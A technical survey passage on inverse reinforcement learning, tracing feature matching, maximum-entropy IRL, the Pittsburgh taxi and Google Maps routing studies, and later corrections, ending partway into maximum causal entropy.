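# Maximum-entropy and Gaussian-process inverse reinforcement learning, and how adversarial imitation grew from them

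## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring, from an agent's recorded behaviour, the reward that the agent seems to pursue. A reward is a number given to each state of the world, or to each state and action, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and a program looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Some authors use cost instead, which is reward with the sign reversed.

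The inverse problem is of practical interest because rewards are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses motorway driving as its example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, the number of lane changes, distance from the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could confidently state the weights for these factors, whereas one of them took two minutes to demonstrate driving to a computer.

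### Markov decision processes

In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) call the Markov decision process by far the most popular model of the agent and its surroundings in IRL. For example, a car travels on a two-lane motorway. The state is the car's lane and the gap to the next car ahead, and the actions are to keep lane or change lane. The dynamics are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. Changing lane puts the car in the other lane, but the gap there depends on the traffic, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

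A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to end. Demonstrations are recorded trajectories of an expert.

Now let the car earn 1 for every second in the right-hand lane and −10 for a collision. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. With γ = 0.9, keeping right forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10, and a collision three steps ahead weighs −7.29. The value of a policy π is the discounted total it earns on average,

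$$V^\pi=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. If the dynamics are available, a planner can find the optimal value of each state by solving

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big],$$

where $T$ stands for the dynamics. The bracketed quantity is the action value $Q^*(s,a)$: what the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards. Reinforcement learning reaches much the same end by trial and error when nobody has the dynamics to hand.

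### Copying actions instead

Behavioural cloning is an obvious shortcut that skips the reward altogether. It treats the demonstrations as states labelled with the right actions, and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. This can work very well. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count ALVINN among the field's earliest successes. ALVINN, a 1988 neural network with a single hidden layer of five units, learned to steer from camera images and drove a vehicle across North America.

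But an action affects the next state, whereas labelling one photograph doesn't affect the next. Suppose the cloned driver drifts a little towards the verge. The expert never drove there, so the demonstrations don't show how to get back, and a second mistake is more likely than the first. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call this covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches when it acts on its own.

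Ross and Bagnell gave the classic bound on the damage in 2010, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates it. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, a trip lasts $H$ steps, and each step can earn at most 1. The clone then makes about ε$H$ errors, each of which may spoil all the remaining steps, so it can lose roughly ε$H^2$. With one error in ten thousand steps, a trip of 100 steps loses up to 1 unit out of 100, and a trip of 1,000 steps loses up to 100 out of 1,000. One remedy is DAgger, an algorithm in which the learner drives and the expert labels the states the learner reaches. The loss then grows only in proportion to $H$, provided that recovering from a single wrong action loses little reward, but the expert has to remain available to label new states.

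It is still unsettled how badly errors compound. Foster and colleagues analysed cloning with the log loss, which penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. They found that for a deterministic expert whose rule does not change over time, error grows linearly rather than quadratically with the horizon, and querying the expert does not improve on this without extra assumptions. For experts who randomise, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied actions such as steering angles and motor torques. They proved that the execution error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in $H$, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. Their proof uses two systems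 that are indistinguishable in the data, and a policy that imitates the expert well enough must destabilise one of them. This is a worst-case result, and error did not grow with the horizon in Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walking task with continuous actions.

Simchowitz and colleagues also point out that their result covers IRL if the learner never interacts with the environment after seeing the demonstrations. So inferring a reward does not by itself fix compounding errors. Practice in the environment or knowledge of the dynamics helps, and a reward gives the learner an objective for that practice.

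The other argument for learning a reward is that it can be optimised again in a new setting. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. If the robot clones the expert, it learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. If it learns to prefer high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a new route. Arora and Doshi add that even a small change in the dynamics, such as more noise in the outcome of each action, can make a learned policy useless but leave the reward as good as before. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that the learner has found the right reward, which turns out to be difficult.

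### Many rewards for one policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and noted that the answer is not unique. For example, if a driver on an empty road always keeps right, that policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for the right lane, a reward of 50 for the right lane, or a penalty of 1 for the left lane. A reward of zero everywhere also fits the driver's behaviour, and any other behaviour, because every policy then earns the same total.

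Even after excluding the all-zero reward, many rewards explain the same policy. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, adding a constant, or applying reward shaping, which adds a difference of state potentials, does not change the optimal policy. Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. They proposed heuristics for choosing among them, such as using linear programming to find the reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. These heuristics are sensible, but the data provide no evidence for them.

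*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) raises a further difficulty alongside the first. To infer reward from behaviour, an algorithm needs a model of how reward produces behaviour, and the true relation between human preferences and human behaviour is very complex. Early work assumed that the expert was optimal. Under that assumption, one wrong turning by a real driver rules out the driver's true reward, because the turning was not optimal under it, but does not rule out the all-zero reward.

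### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate well without settling which reward is correct. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. On the toy road there are two features, being in the right lane and being in a collision, with weights 1 and −10. Adding up each feature along a trajectory, with discounting, gives the feature counts. Write μ(π) for the average feature counts of a policy. The weights do not change along the way, so they come out of the sum:

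$$V^\pi=w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

Everything about a policy that matters to its value is in μ(π). Suppose the expert has an average right-lane count of 8 and a collision count of 0.05, and so a value of 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. Any other policy with the same two counts also earns 7.5. If the true weights were instead −3 and 2, the expert and the imitator would both earn −23.9. The learner need not know the weights, since equal counts give equal value under all of them. Approximate matching is enough for approximate equality. If the two vectors of counts lie within ε of each other, and the weight vector has length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

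$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_E$ stands for the expert's counts.

Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy, computes its counts, and looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it uses a planner or a reinforcement learning program to find the best policy for the new weights, adds that policy to the collection, and searches for weights again. At the end, one can mix the policies by drawing one at random before each trip, so that the average counts come close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm eventually stops, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only a little faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states.

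One experiment compared feature matching with copying the expert on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where 30 per cent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. Only a few of the grid's 64 square blocks had any reward. The copier repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. Feature matching came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while the copier needed far more. The test favoured feature matching, because the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features supplied and the planner had the exact dynamics.

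The driving experiment had no true reward to check against. One author drove a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the experimenters chose a policy by inspection after 30 iterations of the algorithm. In the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator's collision count was 0.1167 and the learned policy's was 0.1332, on a scale where the lane counts add up to one. The learned weight on collisions was positive, at 0.2340. Lane use matched less closely, with a middle-lane count of 0.4667 for the demonstrator and 0.3196 for the learned policy. In the style that stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, the collision weight was only 0.0094, compared with 0.8126 for the middle lane. These weights make sense, but as Abbeel and Ng say, their theoretical guarantee covers only the policy's performance, not the weights.

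Matching the feature counts also doesn't determine a unique policy. On an empty road, an expert might have a right-lane count of 5, half the maximum of 10. A policy that chooses its lane by coin toss at every step averages 5, and so does one that tosses once before setting off and stays in that lane. Both match the expert's count, though the first changes lanes often and the second never does. If the expert cares about smooth driving and the features don't include smoothness, matching the counts no longer guarantees equal performance, and the possible shortfall grows with the part of the reward that the features miss.

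In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) stated this problem in general form. Many policies lead to the same feature counts. When the expert is imperfect, the learner has to mix policies to match the expert's counts, and many mixtures do this equally well. Feature matching provides no rule for choosing among them.

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) instead looked for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. The margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstrated behaviour, and the method penalises each violation. Ziebart and colleagues objected that this works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than everything else, which is common when the expert makes mistakes.

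### Relative entropy and generative adversarial networks

To choose among distributions one needs some measure of how far apart two of them are. The usual one is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. Suppose there are two possible actions, and $p$ gives "keep lane" a probability of 0.9 while $q$ gives it 0.5. Then KL($p$‖$q$) is about 0.37 and KL($q$‖$p$) is about 0.51, so the order matters. KL($p$‖$q$) becomes infinite if $q$ rules out something that happens under $p$, so it penalises $q$ for leaving things out. KL($q$‖$p$) penalises $q$ for producing things that $p$ makes very unlikely. Fitting $q$ to samples from $p$ by maximum likelihood minimises KL($p$‖$q$),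 up to sampling error.

Computing a KL divergence directly requires both probabilities, and often there are only samples. Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, get round this with a classifier. A generator turns random noise into artificial samples, for instance pictures of faces. A discriminator $D$ receives a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. Training lowers the discriminator's classification loss,

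$$L(D)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of real data and $q$ that of the generator. The generator's training pushes the same loss up, by making samples that the discriminator takes for real ones.

For a fixed generator one can work out the best possible discriminator by minimising the loss separately at each $x$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

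$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

$D^*$ is 0.75 for a sample three times as common in the data as in the generator's output. Rearranged, $D^*/(1-D^*)$ equals $p/q$, so a well-trained classifier estimates the ratio of two densities without an explicit formula for either. Putting $D^*$ back into the loss gives log 4 minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$. This divergence is the average of the KL divergences of $p$ and of $q$ from their even mixture. The generator therefore does best when $q$ equals $p$, where the optimal discriminator outputs one half for every sample. In practice, both networks take small alternating steps and neither is ever at its optimum. Training may cycle or leave the generator producing only a few kinds of sample.

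### Six methods, 2008 to 2017

The first paper on generative adversarial imitation learning appeared in June 2016, sixteen months before adversarial IRL in October 2017. Adversarial IRL is thus a precursor only of later adversarial imitation methods. In order of date, the six are:

- Maximum entropy IRL (2008), which settles the choice among distributions that match the feature counts by taking the least committed one.
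- Maximum causal entropy (2010), which corrects the treatment of random outcomes.
- Gaussian-process IRL (2011), which drops the assumption that reward is a weighted sum of features.
- Guided cost learning (March 2016), which trains a neural-network reward without known dynamics.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (June 2016), which trains a policy against a discriminator.
- Adversarial IRL (October 2017), which gives the discriminator a form from which one can recover a reward.

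## Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the Pittsburgh taxi study

Feature matching cannot distinguish between a driver who tosses a coin for the lane every second and one who tosses once before setting off. Ziebart and colleagues resolved this ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, states the principle for imitation as choosing, from the policies consistent with the observed behaviour, the one that assumes the least structure beyond what the data require.

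Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(P)=-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x).$$

The entropy of a distribution $P$ over $N$ outcomes is log $N$ minus the KL divergence of $P$ from the uniform distribution, so it reaches its maximum, log $N$, when all outcomes are equally likely. On a ten-second trip with one choice between two lanes per second, a driver who tosses a coin every second has 1,024 equally likely paths, for an entropy of ln 1,024, or 6.93. A driver who tosses only once has two possible paths and an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. The maximum-entropy principle therefore selects the driver who tosses every second.

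Real drivers don't weave like that. But if right-lane time is the only feature, the constraints don't rule out weaving, and requiring drivers to stay in one lane would add an assumption. Adding lane changes to the features fixes this, because the model then has to match those too.

### The exponential path distribution

Earlier work had reasoned about policies. Ziebart and colleagues reasoned about a distribution over whole paths. Write $f_\zeta$ for the feature counts of a path ζ, here without discounting, and $\tilde f$ for the average counts in the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise

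$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta=\tilde f,\qquad\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)=1.$$

Attach a vector of Lagrange multipliers θ to the feature constraint and a single multiplier λ to the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\zeta)-1+\theta\cdot f_\zeta+\lambda=0,$$

and solving for $P(\zeta)$ gives

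$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

$Z$ is the partition function, the sum of exponentiated reward over all possible paths. The path's reward is $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$, so the multipliers that enforce the matching constraints are also the reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path $e$ (about 2.72) times as likely. Because entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, only one distribution solves the problem.

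The maximum-entropy principle determines which distribution to use, but only partly determines which reward is right. A reward of zero everywhere makes all paths equally likely, so it now fits only drivers who choose at random, and no longer fits every driver. Doubling the reward now changes the predictions too, because it makes drivers more consistent. Reward shaping still can't be detected, because it adds the same amount to every path between a given start and destination, and that amount cancels in the division by $Z$. The scale of the weights is also partly a convention. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity models, note that rescaling the reward and the noise level together leaves behaviour unchanged. Strong preferences with a lot of randomness therefore look the same as weak preferences with little.

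The formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome, as when a driver turns onto a road. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied it by the probabilities of the outcomes. This approximation had a flaw that maximum causal entropy later corrected.

### Fitting the weights

The derivation leaves the values of θ open. One way to find them is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

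$$L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta).$$

Differentiating log $Z$ gives $\sum_\zeta f_\zeta e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}/Z$, which is the model's own average feature count. So

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)f_\zeta,$$

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. The gradient vanishes exactly where the two sets of counts agree, so maximising likelihood and maximising entropy under the constraints lead to the same weights.

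Suppose two routes to the airport differ in one feature, a toll, which counts 1 on the toll road and 0 on the free road. Drivers take the toll road 80 per cent of the time. The model's probability for the toll road is $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$, where θ is the toll's weight. At a weight of 0, this probability is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A step of that size raises the weight to 0.3 and the probability to 0.574, and the gradient falls to 0.226. Further steps converge where $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)=0.8$, so $e^\theta=4$ and θ = ln 4 = 1.386.

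Travel time is not among the features, so the positive toll weight presumably reflects the toll road being faster, not drivers enjoying paying. Tran and colleagues warn that when relevant facts are missing, a fitted reward can reflect constraints, beliefs or gaps in the data. For example, an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare.

When each action has a certain outcome, the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at one. But if every driver in the sample took the toll road, the gradient would be positive at every weight, so the weight would grow without limit. A penalty on large weights prevents this. Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent, a multiplicative update that has much the same effect as penalising the absolute size of the weights. They also noted that the bound on the sampling error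 in the feature counts grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

### Summing over paths without listing them

Each gradient step requires the model's average feature counts, which are sums over all paths. Twenty two-way junctions in a row give more than a million paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every path by using two sweeps over the road network, much like the forward–backward algorithm for conditional random fields, a family of models for labelling sequences.

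In a small example network, a direct road runs from A to B with a reward of −2. Another road runs from A to a junction C with a reward of −1, and two streets run from C to B, each with a reward of −1. All three routes from A to B therefore earn a total of −2.

The backward pass starts at the destination, with $Z_B=1$. At every other junction, it takes each outgoing road, multiplies the exponentiated reward by the $Z$ at the far end, and adds up the results:

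$$Z_s=\sum_a e^{r(s,a)}Z_{s'}.$$

This gives $2e^{-1}$, or 0.736, at C. At A it gives $e^{-2}+e^{-1}\cdot 2e^{-1}=3e^{-2}$, or 0.406. Each $Z_s$ is the partition function for all routes from junction $s$ to the destination. The probability of taking a road is its share of the sum, $e^{r(s,a)}Z_{s'}/Z_s$. At A, the direct road has probability 1/3 and the road to C has probability 2/3. At C, each of the two streets has probability 1/2.

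The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 at A and distributes it along the roads. The direct road receives 1/3, junction C receives 2/3, and each street from C receives 1/3. Multiplying each road's frequency by its features and summing over all roads gives the model's average feature counts. The computation grows with the number of roads and the length of the trip, not with the number of routes. The algorithm must repeat this computation for every new set of weights and every destination.

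The logarithm of $Z_s$ is a soft value function. At A it is −0.90, higher than the −2 for the best single route, because three equally good routes contribute to $Z_A$. Transport economists derived the same recursion separately. In their recursive logit model, which Fosgerau and colleagues published in 2013, a driver at each junction maximises utility plus a random term. Tran and colleagues show that the two models give identical path probabilities on a road network with deterministic outcomes and no discounting.

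Roads also contain loops, which a path can repeat any number of times. Suppose a junction has two loops that return to it, each with a reward of −0.5. There are $2^n$ ways to make $n$ circuits, each weighted by $e^{-0.5n}$, so their total weight is $(2e^{-0.5})^n$, or about $1.21^n$, and the sum over all $n$ grows without limit. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledged that the partition function can diverge even when every reward is negative. In their experiment they limited the model to a set of reasonably good paths, which also made training faster.

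### Label bias

The main probabilistic alternative in 2008 assigned probabilities to single actions. In Bayesian IRL (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) and related work, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In the small network, the best total reward is −2 for both roads out of A, so each road has probability one half. The two streets from C divide the probability of reaching C equally. The three routes therefore have probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, although they earn the same reward, while the maximum entropy model gives them one third each.

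Ziebart and colleagues based their argument on three routes of this kind. They called the fault label bias, a term from the literature on conditional random fields. The action-based model divides probability between routes only at the junction where they part, so routes through a region with many branches get too little. The split also depends on direction, because on the way back all three routes part at B and the model gives them one third each. Worse, the best route may not be the most likely one. If one of the streets from C improves slightly, so that its route earns −1.9, the action-based model gives that route about 28 per cent and the inferior direct road about 47 per cent. The maximum entropy model gives them 36 and 32 per cent.

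The example proves that action-based probabilities can be inconsistent with the reward, but not that giving each route a probability of one third describes drivers well. Suppose the two routes through C share everything but the last hundred metres. A driver might well regard them as one route, which would make 50/25/25 the better forecast. Under the maximum entropy model, opening a third street at the far end of C would raise the shared road's portion of the traffic from two thirds to three quarters, though drivers on the direct road would have little apparent reason to switch. This happens because the principle of maximum entropy is neutral only relative to a list of outcomes, and here the list counts near-duplicates separately. Transport modellers call this the overlap problem. Tran and colleagues list several remedies, including corrections for shared length and nested versions of recursive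 logit.

### Twenty-five taxis in Pittsburgh

To test the method, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the traces to a map with over 300,000 road segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions between segments, which served as actions. They split the traces wherever a cab stopped for long enough, which gave about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

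Each path was described by 22 features: the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed class and on roads with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. The destination was a state with no further cost. All trips shared one set of feature weights, on the assumption that drivers have the same road preferences wherever they are going.

The experimenters compared four kinds of model, each of which predicted a driver's route from the start and end of a trip. The simplest predicted the fastest route from road speeds. The second was the maximum margin method of Ratliff and colleagues. The third was the action-based model, from which the experimenters took either the most likely path or the path with the highest total learned reward. The fourth was maximum entropy. The experimenters measured the share of the distance that the predicted and actual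 routes had in common, and the share of trips for which that overlap reached 90 per cent. For the two models that define probabilities, they also computed the average log probability of the actual paths.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
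| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy came first on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are significant at the 1 per cent level. The improvements are small, however. Maximum entropy leads the best rival by 1.05 percentage points in matched distance and by 2.23 points in the share of well-matched trips, or about 165 of 7,403 trips. In matched distance, it leads maximum margin by 3.5 points and the fastest route, which involves no learning, by less than 6.4 points. All the test trips came from the same 25 drivers, so the study provides no evidence about other drivers or cities.

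Part of the reason is that predicting a single route is a crude test of a probabilistic model. In the toll example, a perfect model still predicts the toll road every time and is wrong on a fifth of the trips. Log probabilities are a better test, and they show a wider gap. The difference of 1.06 means that maximum entropy gave the actual paths about 2.9 times as much probability as the action-based model did, as a geometric average. But this number is less secure. It comes from the training trips according to the paper's text, but from the test trips according to the table caption. The maximum entropy model also spread its probability over a reduced set of good paths, so the comparison was unfair if the action-based model had to cover all paths.

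Ziebart and colleagues converted the learned weights into seconds by setting motorway driving to 65 miles per hour. They found, for instance, a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which counts against routes made of many short roads. The data may not determine such numbers uniquely, so they may not reflect the drivers' preferences. If every segment belongs to one road type and one speed class, the miles by road type and the miles by speed class both add up to the length of the trip. Adding the same penalty per mile to every road type and subtracting it from every speed class would then leave all predictions unchanged.

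Having probabilities for whole paths made a second task possible, that of guessing where a cab is going. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a destination after the driver has gone from A to B is proportional to

$$P(\text{dest})\,\frac{Z_{B\to\text{dest}}}{Z_{A\to\text{dest}}},$$

and the backward pass supplies both partition functions. If the cab has moved away from a destination, the routes that remain are worse than those available at the start, the ratio is small, and the destination becomes unlikely. In one of the paper's cases, a cab heading west ruled out three eastern destinations, and the split between the remaining two depended mostly on how common each was in the training data. Maximum margin planning yields no probabilities and cannot do this.

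### Approximate frequencies in the published algorithm

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) examined the two passes and found that the published algorithm only approximates the state frequencies. Brian Ziebart confirmed this to them. A 2010 revision of the algorithm has the same problem, and most implementations available online follow one of these two versions.

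Their proof uses a world in which the starting state is random and every action leads to every state with equal probability. The forward pass then gives all states the same frequency at every step, whatever the reward, but the exponential distribution makes paths through rewarding states more likely. For example, with two states worth 1 and 0 and paths one state long, the forward pass gives the better state a frequency of 0.5, while the exponential formula gives it 0.73. The gradient is therefore wrong, because it compares the expert's counts with those of a different model.

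Snoswell and colleagues made the passes exact. They also gave the model for random outcomes a stronger justification by proving that, among distributions that match the feature counts, it is the closest in KL divergence to the dynamics alone. Their algorithm accepts demonstrations of different lengths, and padding short paths with a dummy state keeps the running time proportional to the length of the longest path rather than to its square.

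They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent must cross a slippery grid of 16 squares without falling into a hole. From 50 demonstrations they learned a reward, found the best policy for it, and measured how much value that policy lost under the true reward, summed over the states. The average loss was 55.2 for the exact algorithm, 634.0 for the 2008 version and 596.7 for the 2010 version. Even the optimal demonstrator reached the goal in about 82 per cent of attempts. When they removed the failed attempts from the data, the exact algorithm's loss fell to zero, which suggests that its earlier loss came from attributing unlucky outcomes to the demonstrator's preferences.

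A second test repeated the taxi study in Porto, with about 293,000 road segments, 14 features, 13,551 training trips and 5,808 test trips. The exact algorithm matched the drivers' routes best. The 2008 algorithm did no better than a model with random weights and far worse than choosing the shortest route, which had a distance match roughly ten times as high. This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh study, where the method beat every rival. The proof doesn't explain the Porto result, because the outcome of each turn on a road map is certain. One difference is that Ziebart and colleagues trained on a restricted set of good paths, which may have avoided errors that appear when the algorithm runs over the whole network. The Porto result is therefore a reason for caution about the published pseudocode, but it doesn't refute the Pittsburgh results.

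### Route choice at Google Maps

The largest test of the method so far also used road data. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) learned rewards for a worldwide road network of 200 million states. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from people using the app's navigation. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments.

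To make this feasible, they divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They also merged segments where the driver has no choice. This and a second compression step together sped up training 2.7 times. Their new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, follows the maximum entropy policy for the first $H$ steps and assumes the single best route after that. The three learning methods from the Pittsburgh table are special cases of this algorithm: an unlimited horizon gives maximum entropy IRL, a horizon of one gives the action-based model, and a horizon of zero gives maximum margin planning. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy IRL.

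The measure was stricter than in Pittsburgh because a prediction counted only if it matched the whole route exactly. Worldwide, the existing system, which combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties, matched 42.8 per cent of car trips, and the learned reward matched 49.6 per cent. Barnes and colleagues give this as a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For scooters and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24.1 per cent, but that comparison covered only nine metropolitan areas.

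They tested each learning method with several kinds of reward in the same nine areas. The linear reward is a weighted sum of road features, as in 2008. The second kind has a separate weight for every road segment, and the third adds a neural network to those weights. The table gives the share of car trips matched exactly, which was 42.7 per cent for the hand-tuned system.

| Method | Linear reward | Weight per segment | Neural network plus weight per segment |
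|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Action-based | 45.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

The choice of reward model matters far more than the choice between the probabilistic methods. A richer reward raises maximum entropy's score by almost five points, while the action-based model stays within about 0.2 points of maximum entropy in every column. For two-wheelers, the best action-based model was slightly ahead, at 55.5 against 54.9 per cent. Label bias, which was prominent in the 2008 argument, had almost no effect here. One reason may be that Google uses the learned reward only to find the best route and never needs the probabilities. The new algorithm led the next best method by 0.23 points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues call both gains significant, though the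 p-values were 0.051 and 0.122; they argue that their test was conservative.

In practice, diverging partition functions made the loss jump suddenly during maximum-entropy training when rewards came close to zero. Barnes and colleagues proved that the loss becomes infinite once the number of longer paths grows faster than their probabilities shrink, as with the two loops above. They kept training stable by choosing starting values and step sizes carefully. A finite horizon avoids the problem altogether.

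A reward suits routing in Google Maps better than a policy does, because a policy would need a separate set of action probabilities for each destination. Google can compute the reward of each road segment once, store it, and run an ordinary shortest-path search for each request. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map had marked as private because of a gate. The gate is almost never closed and drivers use the road regularly, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. The new reward improves the directions, but it corrects an error in the map and has little to do with drivers' preferences.

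Tran and colleagues add that a platform selects the routes in such data, so the trips may not reflect the preferences of drivers in general. People who follow the app's directions also reproduce its existing choices. Across transport research, they find good evidence that these methods work on whole networks and can predict trips to unseen destinations, but little evidence about how drivers respond to an actual toll or closure.

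### Payment fraud and mixed groups of experts

He, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the method to payment fraud in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treated sequences of fraudulent payments at Ant International, a payment company, as demonstrations. An action is the next payment, with its card, device, amount and delay. The reward is a weighted sum of features, including combinations such as switching cards but keeping the device after the system has rejected a payment as risky. They fit the weights using the 2008 gradient, which is the fraudsters' feature counts minus the model's, and added a penalty on large weights. There are far too many possible payments for a backward pass, so they trained a policy by reinforcement learning and estimated the model's counts from samples. Guided cost learning had earlier used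 sampling to estimate the partition function itself.

Fraud detectors trained with the extra sequences from this policy outperformed detectors that used other generators, and the company tested the approach in its live system. Analysts could trace a suspicious score back to particular habits, which is a good reason to keep the reward linear. The outcomes of the generated payments came from a model that He and colleagues adapted from the company's risk controls, so the learned strategies are only as realistic as that model.

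Pooling demonstrators, as the Pittsburgh study did, hides differences between them. If half the drivers always take the toll road and half always avoid it, the fitted toll weight is zero, which is wrong for every driver. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, fit separate maximum entropy weights to each group while inferring which group each demonstration belongs to. Their method also infers constraints that all groups share, by testing whether forbidding a state makes the demonstrations more probable. They tested it on a six-by-six grid, with ten paths from an agent that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks. It correctly marked the water cells as forbidden, but also marked some harmless cells that neither agent had happened to visit.

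## Maximum causal entropy: the correction for random outcomes

A taxi driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left, so the 2008 model could treat the whole path as the driver's choice. A helicopter pilot in gusty air chooses only part of the path, and the wind decides the rest. For such cases Ziebart and colleagues imagined drawing the result of every possible action in advance. Once the draw is fixed the world is deterministic, so one can apply the exponential path distribution and then average over all draws. There are usually far too many draws for that. They therefore assumed that chance has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every draw, which leaves a simple formula:

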